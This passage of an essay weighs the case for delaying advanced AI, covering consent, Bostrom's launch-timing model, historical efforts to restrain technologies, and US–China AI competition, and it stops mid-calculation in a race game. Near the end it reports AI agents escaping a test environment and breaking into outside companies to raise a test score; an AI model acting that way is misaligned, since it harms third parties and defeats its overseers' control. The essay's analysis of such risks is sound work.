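AI companies have asked hardly anyone for permission, although the whole world would share the danger. Häggström's taxi driver at least asks his passengers. The lack of permission is objectionable even if the risk is small and the developers are right about it, just as a surgeon who operates on a patient without permission does wrong even if the operation succeeds.

Medicine's rule of consent does not transfer easily to whole societies, as Häggström admits. If everyone had a veto, one refusal could stop any large project, and the technical progress that made people richer would have ended long ago. If a majority can decide, the minority has to live with a danger it rejected. People already accept some risks imposed without consent. Drivers endanger pedestrians, for example, which seems tolerable because the risk to each pedestrian is small and most people benefit from road transport.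 The case for requiring consent is much stronger when the danger is grave and a few firms would collect most of the gains.

Häggström would accept collective consent. In 2025 he asked for elections in which informed voters could decide on the risks of AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, he asks that a solid majority of the world's population agree before anyone builds superintelligence. No existing institution could hold such a vote. Patients waiting for a cure have not agreed to a delay either, so requiring consent for a launch but not for a ban favors the status quo, perhaps without justification.

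### Time to form judgement

Jonas thought people would have to change themselves before they could use their new power responsibly. They don't naturally fear for strangers who will live centuries from now, so he said they had a duty to "educate our soul" until the thought of those people's misfortunes could move them. Because nobody can feel fear on command, Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, interprets this as a duty to imagine deliberately what might happen and let it alter one's feelings and judgement. In an earlier essay, *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas also argued that people must seek knowledge that matches the effects of what they do. Gaining that knowledge takes time, as does educating one's feelings.

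The risk that people will lose the ability to check a technology can be a reason to slow it, even if it is perfectly safe. Suppose a court buys a program that recommends fair sentences. Judges with twenty years of sentencing experience can tell when a recommendation is odd, but a judge who has followed the program since her first day may never learn to. Once the older judges retire, the court may have nobody who can check the program. If the court introduces it slowly, new judges can first learn to decide sentences for themselves.

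People acquire judgement mainly through practice, as Aristotle said of the virtues, and they can't practise using a technology they don't have. A doctor learns when to distrust a diagnostic program by working with one and seeing its mistakes. The need for judgement is therefore a better reason to introduce a technology gradually than to withhold it for a decade. If a medical technology were delayed that long, some patients it could have saved would also die while other people matured.

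### What a year's delay costs

About 60 million people die each year. If a technology in full use would prevent a share *s* of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in about 60 million × *s* more deaths. The last column of the table shows how much the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction to save that many of the 8.2 billion people now alive, on average.

| Share of deaths the technology would prevent | Lives lost to one year's delay | Cut in extinction risk that saves as many |
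|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600,000 | 0.007 percentage points |
| 10% | 6 million | 0.07 points |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.4 points |
| 100% | 60 million | 0.7 points |

Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, so the first row roughly matches the loss from delaying a complete cure for malaria by a year. The last row would require a technology that ended death from every cause.

The deaths caused by a one-year delay may be spread over several years. If a treatment takes ten years to reach everyone, starting a year late means slightly fewer people have it in each of those years, and the losses still add up to a full year's worth. The total is smaller if another treatment would soon have had the same effect. The table also counts deaths rather than years of life. A cure for a disease of the very old might give each patient only a few more years, while extinction would take about forty years from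 the average person.

A pause in basic research harms different people from a pause in distributing a finished drug. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* models a one-year halt to all science and assumes that it changes nobody's chance of survival until the missing discoveries would have reached patients. If that takes twenty years, someone who is 85 today will probably lose nothing, someone who is 50 will have slightly worse medicine from the age of 70, and people born more than twenty years from now will have slightly worse medicine all their lives. People dying today therefore have a much stronger objection to withholding a finished treatment than to slowing research.

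### Bostrom's case for an early launch

In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom compares developing it to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to playing Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient at once, but the disease will kill the patient without it, and waiting for a better surgeon is also dangerous. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, and he considers only the interests of people who already exist.

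His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If it goes well, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy as long as

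(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

or when *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33% (1 − 40/60).

Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make the system safer. The launch that gives the longest life expectancy comes after

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

years, or immediately if this is negative. Here *p* is the risk of catastrophe today and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly risk of death is *m*₀ before the launch (1/40) and *m*₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). His formula gives these delays:

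| Risk of catastrophe today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is usually pointless if safety work achieves almost nothing, and people need not wait long if safety work makes progress very quickly. Delays of a decade or more make sense only when the risk is high and falls slowly. Under the second column, someone facing a 20% chance that everyone would die should wait only eight months.

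Bostrom also tries more cautious assumptions. People who value a distant year of life less than a near one should wait longer, and so should people who dislike risking the years they already have. If life after the launch would be twice as good, they should usually wait less. Better ordinary medicine would make waiting less dangerous. If doctors were about to cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, people could wait 50 years for a safer launch with a lower risk of death than they now face over ten years.

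In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that most people would not accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000. If he is right, Bostrom's calculation maximises something that most people don't want maximised. Many people also care about their grandchildren's children and about humanity carrying on, which the model leaves out. In an online discussion of his paper, Bostrom wrote that he doesn't claim its stance is correct, only that it may be one part of a better moral view. He also says in the paper that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

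### If future generations count

Bostrom had planned to analyse the timing for future generations too, but he left that for later work that "might never get done". His formula for existing people can still show how much the best timing depends on whose interests count. In the worked example of the survival condition, the risk from a new technology started at 10% and halved every ten years, and humanity had the best chance of surviving if it waited about 18 years. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, launching at once is best under Bostrom's formula.

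The case for delay is stronger if future people count, because people who do not yet exist lose almost nothing by waiting. A year's delay could lead to 60 million deaths. But if 10¹⁶ people might live in future, lowering the risk of extinction by more than about one in 170 million would save more lives than that in expectation. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, on this view, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk. Delay may not lower that risk if other dangers persist in the meantime.

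Some philosophers deny that merely possible people have any claim on us, since nobody suffers by never being born. Taken strictly, their view implies that it would not matter if everyone now alive had a long, happy life and humanity then ended, which most people find hard to accept. Giving possible people full weight would justify almost any sacrifice by the living, which is also unwelcome. Most people seem to hold a view in between, which would put the best length of delay between those the two views imply.

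### Whether moral progress needs growth

The argument from judgement assumes that people mature while they wait. The Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman has collected evidence that they are more likely to mature while getting richer. He argues that growth, rather than a high standard of living, encourages tolerance, fairness and democracy, according to the introduction to his Carnegie Council talk, *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005). He thinks this is because people compare their lives with their own past as well as with their neighbours' lives. When most of them are better off than before, they feel less threatened if newcomers or minorities do well too.

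Friedman draws his evidence from history, including periods when American democratic values strengthened with growth and weakened in stagnation. *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2006), a review of his book, calls the evidence considerable but not all of it convincing. The Great Depression helped Hitler to power in Germany, as the theory would suggest, but Americans responded to it by electing the government that created Social Security. Friedman treats that as an exception. His account of the Communist countries also fits awkwardly, because there economic failure, not growth, pushed rulers to reform. In *Capitalism, economic growth & democracy* (2007), he writes that China's rulers changed course because they feared what would happen if people stayed poor, and that the Soviet system fell partly because its elite saw living standards slipping further behind the West's. *Is Commerce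 Good for the Soul?* (2018) says that economists still disagree about the wider claim that free markets improve morals, but that the evidence for it has been mounting.

If Friedman is broadly right, halting all technical progress would be a bad way to make people wiser. His evidence is a much weaker argument against delaying one technology. Suppose incomes grow by 2% a year without advanced AI and 3% with it. After ten years, people would be 22% richer with a delay and 34% richer without one. Even with the delay they would still be getting richer, which is what he thinks matters. In *Economic Growth and the Moral Society*, Friedman also says that the gains must reach the population at large. If AI made its owners rich while most wages stagnated, as wages did for decades in early industrial England, it might speed up growth without bringing the moral benefits.

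### Machines as moral advisers

AI might also improve moral judgement directly. Bostrom expects that a well-aligned superintelligence could explain the likely consequences of decisions that affect the whole world and help governments avoid war. In 2018 the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor" for individuals, which would gather the relevant facts and apply the user's own principles without tiredness or favouritism. A family deciding whether to end a relative's life support could use it to learn what doctors expect and which of the family's own reasons conflict. If such advice worked, delaying AI would also delay better moral judgement, which is one of the things people were supposed to gain by waiting.

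An AI adviser that starts from its user's principles could make a bigot more consistent in his bigotry. People may also stop exercising their own judgement if a machine always offers an answer. In a 2023 experiment, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues gave Americans advice from ChatGPT on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. ChatGPT had argued for both sides on different occasions. Its advice shifted people's answers even when they knew it came from a machine, and they underestimated its influence. That version of ChatGPT is now old, but a more persuasive successor could make the problem worse.

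Human advisers make different mistakes from one another, but if hundreds of millions of people consult the same AI system, one error could mislead them all in the same direction. Bostrom himself worries that AI systems not far short of superintelligence could damage people's ability to think together. This danger depends on how people use the systems. A program that sets out the arguments and leaves the decision to users gives them more practice in judgement than one that gives a verdict.

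### Who may impose a delay

In Bostrom's calculation, the best time to launch depends on a person's age, health and quality of life. A healthy 25-year-old can wait twenty years for a safer launch, but an 80-year-old with cancer would probably die first. People whose lives are hard also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. If the worst off have the strongest claims, as many moral philosophers believe, the launch should come even earlier than his averages imply.

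Someone might reply that the old have already had their share and that life beyond about seventy adds little, which would favour the young and so a longer delay. Bostrom answers that old age seems to have little value mainly because of illness and loneliness, which better medicine could change. Even now, more than two thirds of hospital patients over 80 told researchers they would give up at most a month of a year's life in exchange for excellent health.

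Developing a technology faster helps the poor only if it reaches them. Drugs that turned HIV into a manageable disease were available in rich countries from 1996, yet by 2003 very few of the Africans who needed the drugs were taking them. A government that delays a technology could meanwhile pay for vaccines and mosquito nets. These would save poor people's lives, though not necessarily the lives of the people harmed by the delay.

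The people who decide will often have interests of their own. Developers gain from going early, while officials tend to prefer delay because the public can see the victims of a bad drug but not the people harmed by the lack of a good one. In the United States, Frances Kelsey became famous for refusing to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. If the drug had been a cure for a fatal disease, the same refusal would have killed people, and few of their families would have known. Bostrom adds that if the people who control the launch always come from groups that lose little by waiting, such as those who are neither very old nor very sick, each new group may find its own reasons for delay.

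Jonas doubted that democracies would accept the necessary sacrifices, and he speculated about a benevolent tyranny and even about deceiving the public for its own good. His critics read this as support for both. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, interprets it as a further warning, meant to frighten people into acting while they could still choose. Either way, a ruler who lied about the danger would deny people the chance to consent, and giving them that chance is one of the main reasons for slowing down. An elected legislature has a better claim to impose a delay, especially if it hears from patients, publishes its evidence and sets a date for a new vote. But it doesn't represent people in other countries who would also have to wait for a delayed cure.

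### Failing to help and causing harm

Most people think killing someone is worse than letting them die. If they are right, the deaths from a delay count for less than the deaths from a disastrous launch. Suppose causing a death is ten times as bad as failing to prevent one. To be worthwhile for people now alive, a delay that resulted in 6 million deaths would then have to lower the risk of extinction by only about 0.007 percentage points, instead of 0.07.

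In 1975 the philosopher James Rachels challenged the moral distinction between killing and letting die with a story about two men who each want a young cousin dead for the inheritance. One drowns the boy in his bath. The other plans to, but finds the boy already drowning and watches him die. Rachels thought both men behave equally badly, and concluded that the distinction doesn't matter in itself. His example is persuasive partly because both men want the boy to die and the second could save him with no effort. A chemist who becomes a pianist instead of looking for a cancer cure wants nobody to die, and hardly anyone would call her a killer.

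A government that bans a technology stops other people from saving lives, so it is less like the pianist than like a man on a beach who holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns. Most people would think that nearly as bad as killing the swimmer. But the man would have a good defence if the lifeguard was about to drive a motorboat through a crowd of other swimmers, he had good reason to think so, and there was no safer way to reach the drowning swimmer.

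## Past attempts to slow or renounce a technology

Premise 4 assumes that people can slow a technology if they decide to. Von Neumann doubted this, but a pope, shoguns, English monarchs, naval powers and biologists have all tried. Restraint should be easier when only a few actors must agree, when violations are visible, when the technology has little military value, when people have a substitute for what they give up, and when they share a moral norm against the technology.

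### A church ban on archery

In April 1139 Pope Innocent II held a general council in Rome, which at least five hundred churchmen attended, according to EWTN's *History and Text*. The council's 29th canon forbade anyone to use "that murderous art of crossbowmen and archers" against Christians, on pain of exclusion from the Church. The only stated reason was that the art was hateful to God, and the ban had no end date. It did not apply to use against non-Christians. It covered ordinary bows as well as crossbows, though popular accounts often describe it as a ban on crossbows.

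uCatholic, a religious blog, explains the ban by class interest, because a peasant with a crossbow and little training could kill a knight. This fits the crossbow better than the ordinary bow, which took years to master, and the canon doesn't mention knights or peasants. The same council condemned tournaments and renewed a truce that forbade fighting on certain days. A general wish to reduce violence among Christians explains the ban at least as well.

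The Church's ban on crossbows failed, and Christian kings kept hiring crossbowmen. Richard I of England, who had used them widely, died in 1199 after a crossbow bolt hit him at a siege in France. Many church lawyers came to hold that the canon did not apply in a just war, and most rulers thought their own wars were just. The Church may well have been sincere, but a prince who obeyed the ban alone would have faced enemy archers without any of his own.

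### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Japan's renunciation of guns, the most famous example of a society giving up a weapon, is largely a myth. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued that the Japanese, who had become expert makers and users of guns in the 16th century, gave them up for more than two hundred years after 1637. Kirkus Reviews (1979) called this history's one case of "successfully turning back the clock". In a passage reproduced by the Nippon Foundation, Perrin recommended Japan's experience as a model for controlling nuclear weapons.

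Enomoto (2018) explains in *Giving Up the Gun?* that Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's account since the 1980s. In 1588 the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered villagers to hand over their weapons, but his officials mainly wanted to stop them carrying swords, which marked out the warrior class. Villagers kept guns to hunt and to protect their crops. In 1687 villagers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households owned 436 guns in 1745, and the number of guns had risen to 586 by 1836. Gunsmiths also did not stop work in 1637. Gunsmiths in the city of Sakai made 3,883 guns in 1653, although by about 1700 they were making around 500 a year.

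The Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled Japan from 1603 to 1867, did restrain guns in two other ways. From 1607 it tried to confine gunmaking to one town under its supervision, and it later paid gunsmiths there a stipend whether or not they made anything, so they would have no reason to sell guns in secret. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021) quotes Alexander Astroth in Perrin's defence. Astroth argues that the government deliberately ended manufacture and innovation, and that peace alone would not have done so. He overstates the end of manufacture, but innovation nearly stopped. The Japanese knew of the flintlock by 1643 but never adopted it widely.

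The shogunate also restrained people from shooting one another. In 1610 it threatened to wipe out any village whose people used guns, bows or spears in a quarrel over land or water. Enomoto describes an informal agreement between lords and villagers that neither would fire on the other. Villagers brought guns to protests but used them to signal. The main exception was the Amakusa uprising of 1637–38, in which both sides shot to kill. One lord then confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor returned them in 1639.

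Japan's restraint in using guns came mainly from self-interest. The shogunate wanted to prevent rebellion, lords feared losing their legitimacy if they shot their own villagers, and villagers no longer had to defend themselves against raiders. Warriors did not regard guns as shameful, and they turned marksmanship into a martial art with its own schools and secret scrolls.

*A giant step back*, a 1979 review in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, accepted Perrin's history but doubted that it proved technology can be controlled, because the Japanese had acted during a long peace in a feudal and "closed" country. The objection also applies to the corrected history, because the shogunate could let its guns grow old only while no foreign power threatened it. When American warships arrived in 1853, it could not safely refuse the American demands.

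### Enclosure and the rate of change

English monarchs tried to slow enclosure, which put land that villagers had farmed or grazed in common under one person's control, usually behind a hedge or fence. Many early enclosers turned ploughland into sheep pasture, which needed far fewer workers. From at least the 1490s until the 1640s, the Crown fought the resulting loss of villages with laws, inquiries and fines. Two acts of 1597 required landlords to rebuild farmhouses they had allowed to decay and to plough up land they had converted to pasture since Elizabeth I became queen. The stated aim was to prevent depopulation, which also threatened the country's defences.

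Nineteenth-century historians considered England's laws against enclosure useless because enclosure won in the end. The economic historian Karl Polanyi replied in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that a policy that fails to stop a change can still slow it. He thought the rate of change was often "of no less importance than the direction", and easier for a government to alter. People who lost their land needed time to find other work, so the outcome depended on whether enclosure displaced them faster than they could adjust. In his view, England escaped grave damage only because the Crown slowed enclosure to a pace people could bear.

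Suppose enclosure will eventually displace 10,000 families, and towns and workshops can take in 400 a year. If landlords displace 1,000 families a year for ten years, 6,000 will be without a living at the peak. If they displace 500 a year for twenty years, the peak is 2,000. In both cases the last family finds work after 25 years, but the slower pace cuts the total hardship by two thirds, from 75,000 family-years without a living to 25,000, even though the same number of families are displaced.

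Slowing enclosure helps only if new jobs keep appearing at the same rate. Polanyi himself says the growth of weaving depended on the supply of English wool. If halving the pace of enclosure also halved the number of new jobs, 6,000 families would still be without a living at the worst point, the last of them would wait 50 years, and total hardship would double to 150,000 family-years.

Polanyi's history is harder to defend than his principle. He concedes that the laws against enclosure never seem to have obstructed it seriously. Some landlords ploughed a single furrow across a pasture so that it counted as ploughland, and others packed juries with their own servants. It is difficult to see how such ineffective laws could have saved the country from enclosure.

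The pace of enclosure gives him some support. By the historian J. R. Wordie's estimates, landowners had enclosed at most 45% of England by 1500 and 47% by 1600, then another 24% in the 17th century. Enclosure was thus slow in the 16th century, when the Crown resisted it. But prices could also explain the slow pace. According to the University of Toronto lecture notes *Agrarian Changes in Early Modern Europe, 1500* (2012), the boom in cloth exports that had made sheep so profitable ended in 1552, and prices from the 1550s to the 1620s favoured crops. Bradley, in *The Enclosures in England*, doubts that wool prices drove the movement at all. She argues that owners converted exhausted cropland to grass to rest the soil, and finds that conversion to pasture continued through the 17th century with "apparently unabated vigor". The country also survived the faster enclosure of that century, though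 the Crown's controls were gone for part of it. By then, however, many landlords were enclosing land for crops, which put fewer people out of work.

Economic historians have also disputed a premise of Polanyi's argument. He thought that only a market economy could be relied on to provide new work for displaced people, and that Tudor England did not have one. Hejeebu and McCloskey (2004), in *Polanyi and the History of Capitalism*, reply that the English were buying and selling land on a large scale from the 14th century, when half the peasantry already worked for wages. If so, displaced families had more ways to earn a living than Polanyi allowed. But the reply doesn't address the enclosure laws, and a labour market can exist without creating jobs fast enough.

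Both moral conviction and self-interest lay behind the policy against enclosure. Bishops and reformers condemned enclosers for robbing the poor, while the Crown wanted taxpayers, soldiers and, by the 1630s, a weapon against the gentry in Parliament. Local enforcement was weak because the people expected to enforce the laws often profited from breaking them. Enclosed land could be worth two or three times as much as open land.

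### The Hague in 1899

The first big international attempt to halt an arms race came from Russia. In August 1898 Tsar Nicholas II's government invited other states to a conference, warning that growing armaments were crushing their peoples and would cause the disaster they were meant to prevent. Russia also had a financial motive, since Austria-Hungary was preparing to buy new quick-firing artillery that Russia could not easily afford to match.

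Delegates from 26 states met at The Hague in May 1899. Russia proposed that they stop increasing their armies and military budgets for five years. A German delegate answered that taxes were not crushing his people, and no other great power pressed the plan. The conference agreed only that limits would be desirable. Within a decade, Britain and Germany were racing to build dreadnoughts.

The 1899 Hague Peace Conference adopted three narrow bans. One prohibited armies from dropping explosives from balloons for five years, when hardly anyone could do so effectively. By 1907, aircraft looked more promising, and several powers refused to renew the ban. Another prohibited shells designed to spread poisonous gas. In April 1915 German troops released chlorine near Ypres from cylinders, which the ban on shells did not cover, and soon both sides were firing gas shells as well.

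The third ban, on bullets that expand in the body, has largely lasted in wars between states. Britain had used these bullets in its colonial wars and at first defended them, but accepted the ban in 1907. The stated reason was humanitarian, and that probably mattered, but armies also gave up very little, since an ordinary bullet will usually put a soldier out of action. Governments that honoured this ban abandoned the others once the weapons looked useful.

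### The Washington treaty and its end

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited weapons that governments valued highly. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning new battleships that none of them could comfortably afford. Britain was deeply in debt, the American Congress was reluctant to pay, and Japan was spending roughly a third of its national budget on its navy. The three countries, France and Italy agreed to scrap many ships and build almost no new battleships for ten years. The treaty allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, or 60% as much. France and Italy were allowed 175,000 tons each.

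The stated purposes of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 were to preserve peace and reduce the burden of competition in armaments. Many voters were sick of war, but cost seems to have been the deciding factor. It also helped that nobody could hide a battleship, since each took about three years to build in a shipyard that foreign officers could watch. Some countries did later lie about their ships' weight.

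Limits on battleships shifted some of the competition to other kinds of ship. Navies built large cruisers up to the treaty's limit for that class, until another treaty in 1930 also restricted cruisers in the three largest fleets. The United States and Japan also turned four unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, which the treaty permitted. Two of them, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

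Japan's naval officers had always resented the 60% limit, and as the army and navy gained power in Tokyo, the government came to agree that the treaty was a bad bargain. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty lapsed two years later. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, which was nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. The treaty had slowed the most expensive part of the naval race for about 14 years.

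### Germ weapons and the Soviet programme

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and germs were slow and unpredictable on a battlefield. They were also cheap, so developing them further might mainly have shown poorer countries how to threaten the United States. Nixon's decision opened the way to the Biological Weapons Convention, whose preamble says that using such weapons would be "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". The convention indefinitely bans developing, producing and stockpiling them. Governments began to sign it in 1972, and it took effect in 1975.

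The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that the government founded in the early 1970s. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the wider programme, which prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. In 1992, after defectors had described the programme, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

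The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and inspection would be difficult because a factory can use the same tanks to grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons program Biopreparat, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would expose company secrets without catching cheats.

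More than 180 states have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, and no government openly claims a right to keep germ weapons. The moral norm against these weapons probably explains why even the Soviet Union hid its programme. But the norm did not stop that programme, and the United States first held back because it judged the weapons to be of little use to it.

### Biologists who stopped themselves

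In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect laboratory workers and spread. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into them. Unlike the Bishop of Ripon's call for a ten-year holiday from science, the letter specified which experiments to delay and what was to happen in the meantime.

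Scientists seem to have obeyed the voluntary pause almost everywhere. It had lasted about seven months when about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules matched to the risk. The riskiest experiments would need sealed laboratories, or bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and a few would still have to wait. The American government issued guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within three years because no evidence of danger had appeared.

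Moral conviction was a major reason for the moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments. Paul Berg had already postponed one of his own experiments after colleagues raised concerns. The scientists also hoped to keep legislators from writing the rules. The moratorium was easier to maintain because few laboratories had the necessary skills, most depended on the same public funders, and a researcher who broke it could not publish the result without revealing the violation. The experiments turned out to be much safer than people had feared, so the case shows that scientists can pause their research, but not that this pause prevented a disaster.

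In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in the journal *Science* asked researchers not to try to make mirror bacteria, which they thought were at least a decade away, and asked funders not to pay for the work. The molecules of life come in one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural proteins consist of left-handed building blocks, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. The scientists warned that people's immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

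The biologist Kate Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project. In 2025 scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss which research should be restricted, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on mirror cells. At the end of that year, restraint still depended on voluntary promises rather than a treaty.

The remaining dispute is mostly about the earlier steps towards a mirror cell. Chemists want to make mirror-image proteins as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and the 2024 warning did not oppose this. A mirror ribosome, which would assemble these proteins, would make the drugs much easier to produce but would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. Ting Zhu, who builds mirror-image enzymes in China, has argued that mirror organisms remain remote and that broad restrictions could hold up useful research.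 For now, scientists are holding back from making mirror cells mainly out of moral conviction, but hardly anyone has to give up anything valuable to do so. That may change as a mirror cell becomes easier to make.

### The five conditions compared

The table rates each case on the five conditions. It lists expanding bullets and Russia's proposed arms freeze separately because they turned out so differently.

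| Case | Few actors | Visible violations | Low military value | Substitutes | Shared norm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archery, 1139 | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Failed |
| Guns in Japan | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Innovation slowed, guns kept |
| Enclosure | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Slowed slightly, if at all |
| Arms freeze, 1899 | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | Failed |
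| Expanding bullets | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly lasted |
| Battleships, 1922 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Lasted 14 years |
| Germ weapons | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mostly lasted, with major cheating |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lasted as long as intended |
| Mirror bacteria | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Too early to judge |

Five of these attempts succeeded at least in part: guns in Japan, expanding bullets, battleships, germ weapons and recombinant DNA. In all five, people had at least a partial substitute for what they gave up. The shogun's warriors had swords and old guns, the naval powers had cruisers and carriers, and the United States had nuclear weapons. Three of the five successes involved few actors, and none of the failures did. In every success except battleships, the technology had low military value, at least in part.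 But enclosure had no military value, and attempts to stop it still failed because it made landlords rich. Success seems to depend on how much the technology is worth to the people who would have to give it up.

The ban on archery failed even though violations were easy to see, because nobody could punish the kings who paid the archers. Visibility probably matters more when the parties can retaliate, as the naval powers could by building ships of their own. A shared norm was strongest in the two biological cases that have ended. It restrained the DNA scientists, who gave up a few months' work, but not the Soviet government, which thought its security was at stake.

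These patterns are only suggestive. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and only eight cases have a known result. The ratings are also debatable, and anyone who knows how a case ended may be tempted to adjust them to fit. For example, a substitute is especially easy to identify once people have managed without the original technology.

The cases also have the same kind of selection effect as the list of harmed societies, because people remember them for being dramatic or supporting an argument, as Perrin's did. A different list might include human cloning, nuclear power or the spread of nuclear weapons, and might make other conditions seem more important.

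## Whether the argument holds for artificial intelligence

People often call the development of AI an arms race between the United States and China, and some of the two governments' actions fit the description. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Earlier that week the US government had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent.

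Bessent added that China had ordered few of the second-tier chips it could still buy, because it was trying to make its own. This is the security dilemma again, since the limits give China a reason to build an industry that the United States can't restrict. Bessent thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind, so the limits may still slow China overall.

### How AI competition differs from an arms race

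Private companies lead AI development, and they compete for customers and investors as well as for national advantage. Many of them are American, so one American law could slow several at once, whereas no British law could have slowed the German navy. But the companies would still compete commercially even if the United States and China became allies. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said at the Vatican's presentation of *Magnifica Humanitas* that every leading laboratory worked under incentives that could "sometimes conflict with doing the right thing" (The Straits Times, *Pope Leo urges world to 'slow down' on AI*).

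Most uses of AI are civilian. The same AI model might help a hospital read scans and an army choose targets, whereas a battleship was no use to a hospital. Even the country that loses the race might get better medicines from AI, so losing should be less frightening than losing a naval race. But halting AI would mean giving up far more than halting battleships did. AI may also be worth far more to its owners than enclosure was to the Tudor landlords who evaded the laws against it, so its owners may have a stronger motive to evade a halt.

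AI systems can also act by themselves, whereas a dreadnought stayed in harbour until officers ordered it out. AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision and sometimes do things nobody ordered. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

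Breaking into two companies is far less serious than endangering a society, but the incident shows that a laboratory can lose control of a system while testing it, before anyone has bought or deployed it. In an ordinary arms race, a weapon mainly endangers the enemy. If an AI system could get out of control and do enormous damage, its developer would be among the victims, so the leader in the race would have a reason for caution that the British navy never had.

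AI fits the definition of technological acceleration better than that of an arms race. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the recent doubling time closer to four months, which is still an acceleration.

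Anthropic also reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models had gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. These figures come from the companies themselves, and writing most of the code doesn't mean doing most of the research. But if AI speeds up AI research, progress could accelerate even without a rival to race against.

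### The race as a game

A simple game shows why two developers might race even if both fear the result. Each chooses either to race towards superintelligence or to halt. If only one races and nothing goes wrong, it wins a prize worth 10 and the other gets 0. If both race and nothing goes wrong, they split the prize and get 5 each. If both halt, each gets 6, because they keep the benefits of existing AI and save the expense of racing. If either races, there is a chance *p* of a catastrophe, in which case nobody wins a prize and each loses 20.

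Suppose the rival halts. Halting is then worth 6, and racing is worth

10(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 10 − 30*p*

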